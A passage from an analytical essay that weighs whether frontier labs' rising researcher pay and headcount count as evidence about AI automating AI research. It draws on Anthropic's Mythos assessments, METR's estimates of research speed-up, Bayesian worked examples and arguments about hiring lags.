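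Anthropic found similar but milder weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 in September. The company judged from daily use that the model was not close to replacing its research staff, "especially relatively senior ones". Mythos 5.1 also scored below 85% on an internal test in which models diagnose technical problems from Anthropic's past. The company thinks a full replacement for its research staff would score at least 85%. METR tested the model before its release and found that its research judgement was still below expert level. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate frontier projects that take several weeks.

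Anthropic's definition of replacement is also looser than the one that matters for hiring. Its safety policy counts AI as competitive if it costs up to five times as much as the staff it would replace. A model could meet that standard and still cost $4 million a year to do the job of a researcher who earns $1 million. The lab would then have good reason to keep her and to hire similar researchers.

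By November the main dispute was about speed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's decision that its newest model did not trigger the policy's category for automated research. He cited METR's estimate that research at the company had nearly doubled in speed. He may be right about the threshold, but a lab can double its research speed without replacing any researchers.

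### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far rising pay and staff should change one's mind. Multiply the probability one gave each explanation beforehand by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true. Then divide each result by their total:

P(explanation | evidence) = P(explanation) × P(evidence | explanation) ÷ total.

The numbers below are illustrative. They start with equal probabilities for all four explanations.

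| Explanation | Probability before | Chance that pay and staff rise | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds little | 25% | 0.95 | 33% |
| AI complements researchers | 25% | 0.9 | 32% |
| Labs expect replacement soon | 25% | 0.8 | 28% |
| Labs are replacing researchers now | 25% | 0.2 | 7% |

The evidence counts heavily against replacement now but barely distinguishes between the other three explanations. The chance of seeing this evidence if replacement were happening now is 0.2 rather than zero, because pay could still rise for a few star researchers and a lab short of chips might keep hiring people even if AI could do their jobs. If that chance were 0.5, the probability of replacement now would fall only to 16%.

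Starting probabilities matter more for the other explanations. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to labs expecting replacement soon, 30% to complementarity, and 10% to each of the others. After seeing pay and staff rise, she would raise the probability of the first explanation to only 51%. Someone who began with a low probability would also have little reason to raise it.

The evidence on junior hiring helps a little. Suppose the chance of seeing mostly experienced recruits is 0.5 if AI adds little, 0.8 if it complements researchers or labs expect replacement soon, and 0.9 if labs are replacing researchers now. If we start from the probabilities in the last column of the table, the probability that AI adds little falls from 33% to 24%, while complementarity rises to 36%, replacement soon to 32% and replacement now to 9%. The ratio between complementarity and replacement soon does not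 change, because mostly experienced recruits are equally likely under both.

METR's estimates of how fast research is going are much better evidence against the idea that AI adds little than hiring patterns are, because METR measured the speed directly, though roughly.

### How old is the evidence?

Headcounts reflect decisions that a lab made months earlier. A lab might approve a job in January and sign a contract in April, with the recruit starting in July and appearing in the September headcount. Between March and August 2026, Claude went from leading 1% of Anthropic's research to leading 26%, so some of the people in the September headcount were hired when AI could do much less.

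Stock compensation costs respond even more slowly to changes in a lab's expectations, because companies usually record the cost of a grant over the period in which it vests. A $4 million grant from 2025 may add about $1 million a year to personnel costs until 2029, even if the lab has since changed its view of AI. A rise in stock-based compensation this year therefore partly reflects what managers believed last year or the year before.

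The causes of progress changed just as quickly. In April, Anthropic attributed a recent jump in its models' abilities to advances people had made without much help from AI. By the autumn, METR tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though Lorica notes that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anyone who used contracts from late 2025 to judge how much research AI was doing in late 2026 would have missed most of this change.

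Anthropic concluded in August that the risk from automated research was low, but acknowledged in September that its measures would struggle to detect very recent acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a lab can't be sure how its models were affecting its research over the summer, its hiring plans can't have fully accounted for that effect.

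### Would hiring change before or after automation?

Elsewhere in the economy, hiring has reacted slowly to AI. Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard working paper on 62 million workers. At companies that adopted AI, junior hiring fell by nearly 8% within six quarters, because the companies created fewer new positions rather than laying people off. Labs should react faster than most companies, since they see new models first and employ people who know how to use them. But AI's role in a lab's research can change in much less than six quarters.

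Job openings should change well before headcount does. Suppose a lab with 2,000 research staff stops hiring and 10% of them leave each year. Its openings drop to zero at once, but it still has 1,800 people a year later. An outsider looking only at headcount might attribute the decline to ordinary turnover.

Junior hiring could fall even before AI can do junior work. If a beginner needs six months to learn the job and another year to repay the cost of training, a lab should stop hiring beginners about 18 months before it expects AI to take over that job. Experienced people become useful within weeks, so the lab could keep hiring them until shortly before AI takes over their jobs. Clark describes the same pattern at Anthropic but attributes it to the greater value of intuition, so the pattern alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

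Total research staff would probably start to fall only after automation had begun. A lab needs time and chips to put a capable model to work, and it may keep people on because it isn't sure the model is reliable, which would be reasonable after an experience like the 160 reruns. A lab could therefore be replacing researchers for several months before its headcount fell, so a growing staff in September is weak evidence about how many researchers it will want in March.

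### Do lab leaders know what AI can do?

Hiring shows what lab leaders believe, and they could be wrong. People who work with a new model tend to overestimate it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. METR later said it suspected that such surveys at Anthropic had produced overestimates. Several employees also claimed in the first weeks that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. The company investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

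Overconfidence about AI's abilities strengthens the sceptic's case. If leaders think AI is better than it is, we would expect them to hire too few researchers, yet they have been hiring as fast as they can. Overconfidence about the company itself has the opposite effect, because a chief executive who is sure of winning a trillion-dollar race will overpay for anyone who might help, including researchers whose work AI could soon do for much less. Both kinds are probably common at frontier labs, and pay data can't separate them.

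Outsiders haven't always done better. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that AI would speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate was close to 2 times. People inside the labs had been saying for some time that progress was getting faster, so they seem to have been closer to the truth than the sceptics outside. Still, METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to interpret it.

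Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than researchers at frontier labs. Lab researchers may believe in it because they have seen unreleased models. They may also have joined a lab because they already believed in it, in which case their agreement with their employers is weak evidence that such progress is likely.

Rival labs imitate one another, so a second lab's decision to raise pay and hire more people may be weaker evidence than the first's. In the worked example, one lab's rising pay and staff lowered the probability that AI is replacing researchers now from 25% to 7%. If a second lab independently did the same, the probability would fall below 2%. If it was only copying the first, its decision would add no evidence and the probability should stay at 7%. OpenAI overhauled its pay after Meta began recruiting OpenAI's staff, so its decision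 was probably partly independent and partly a response to Meta.
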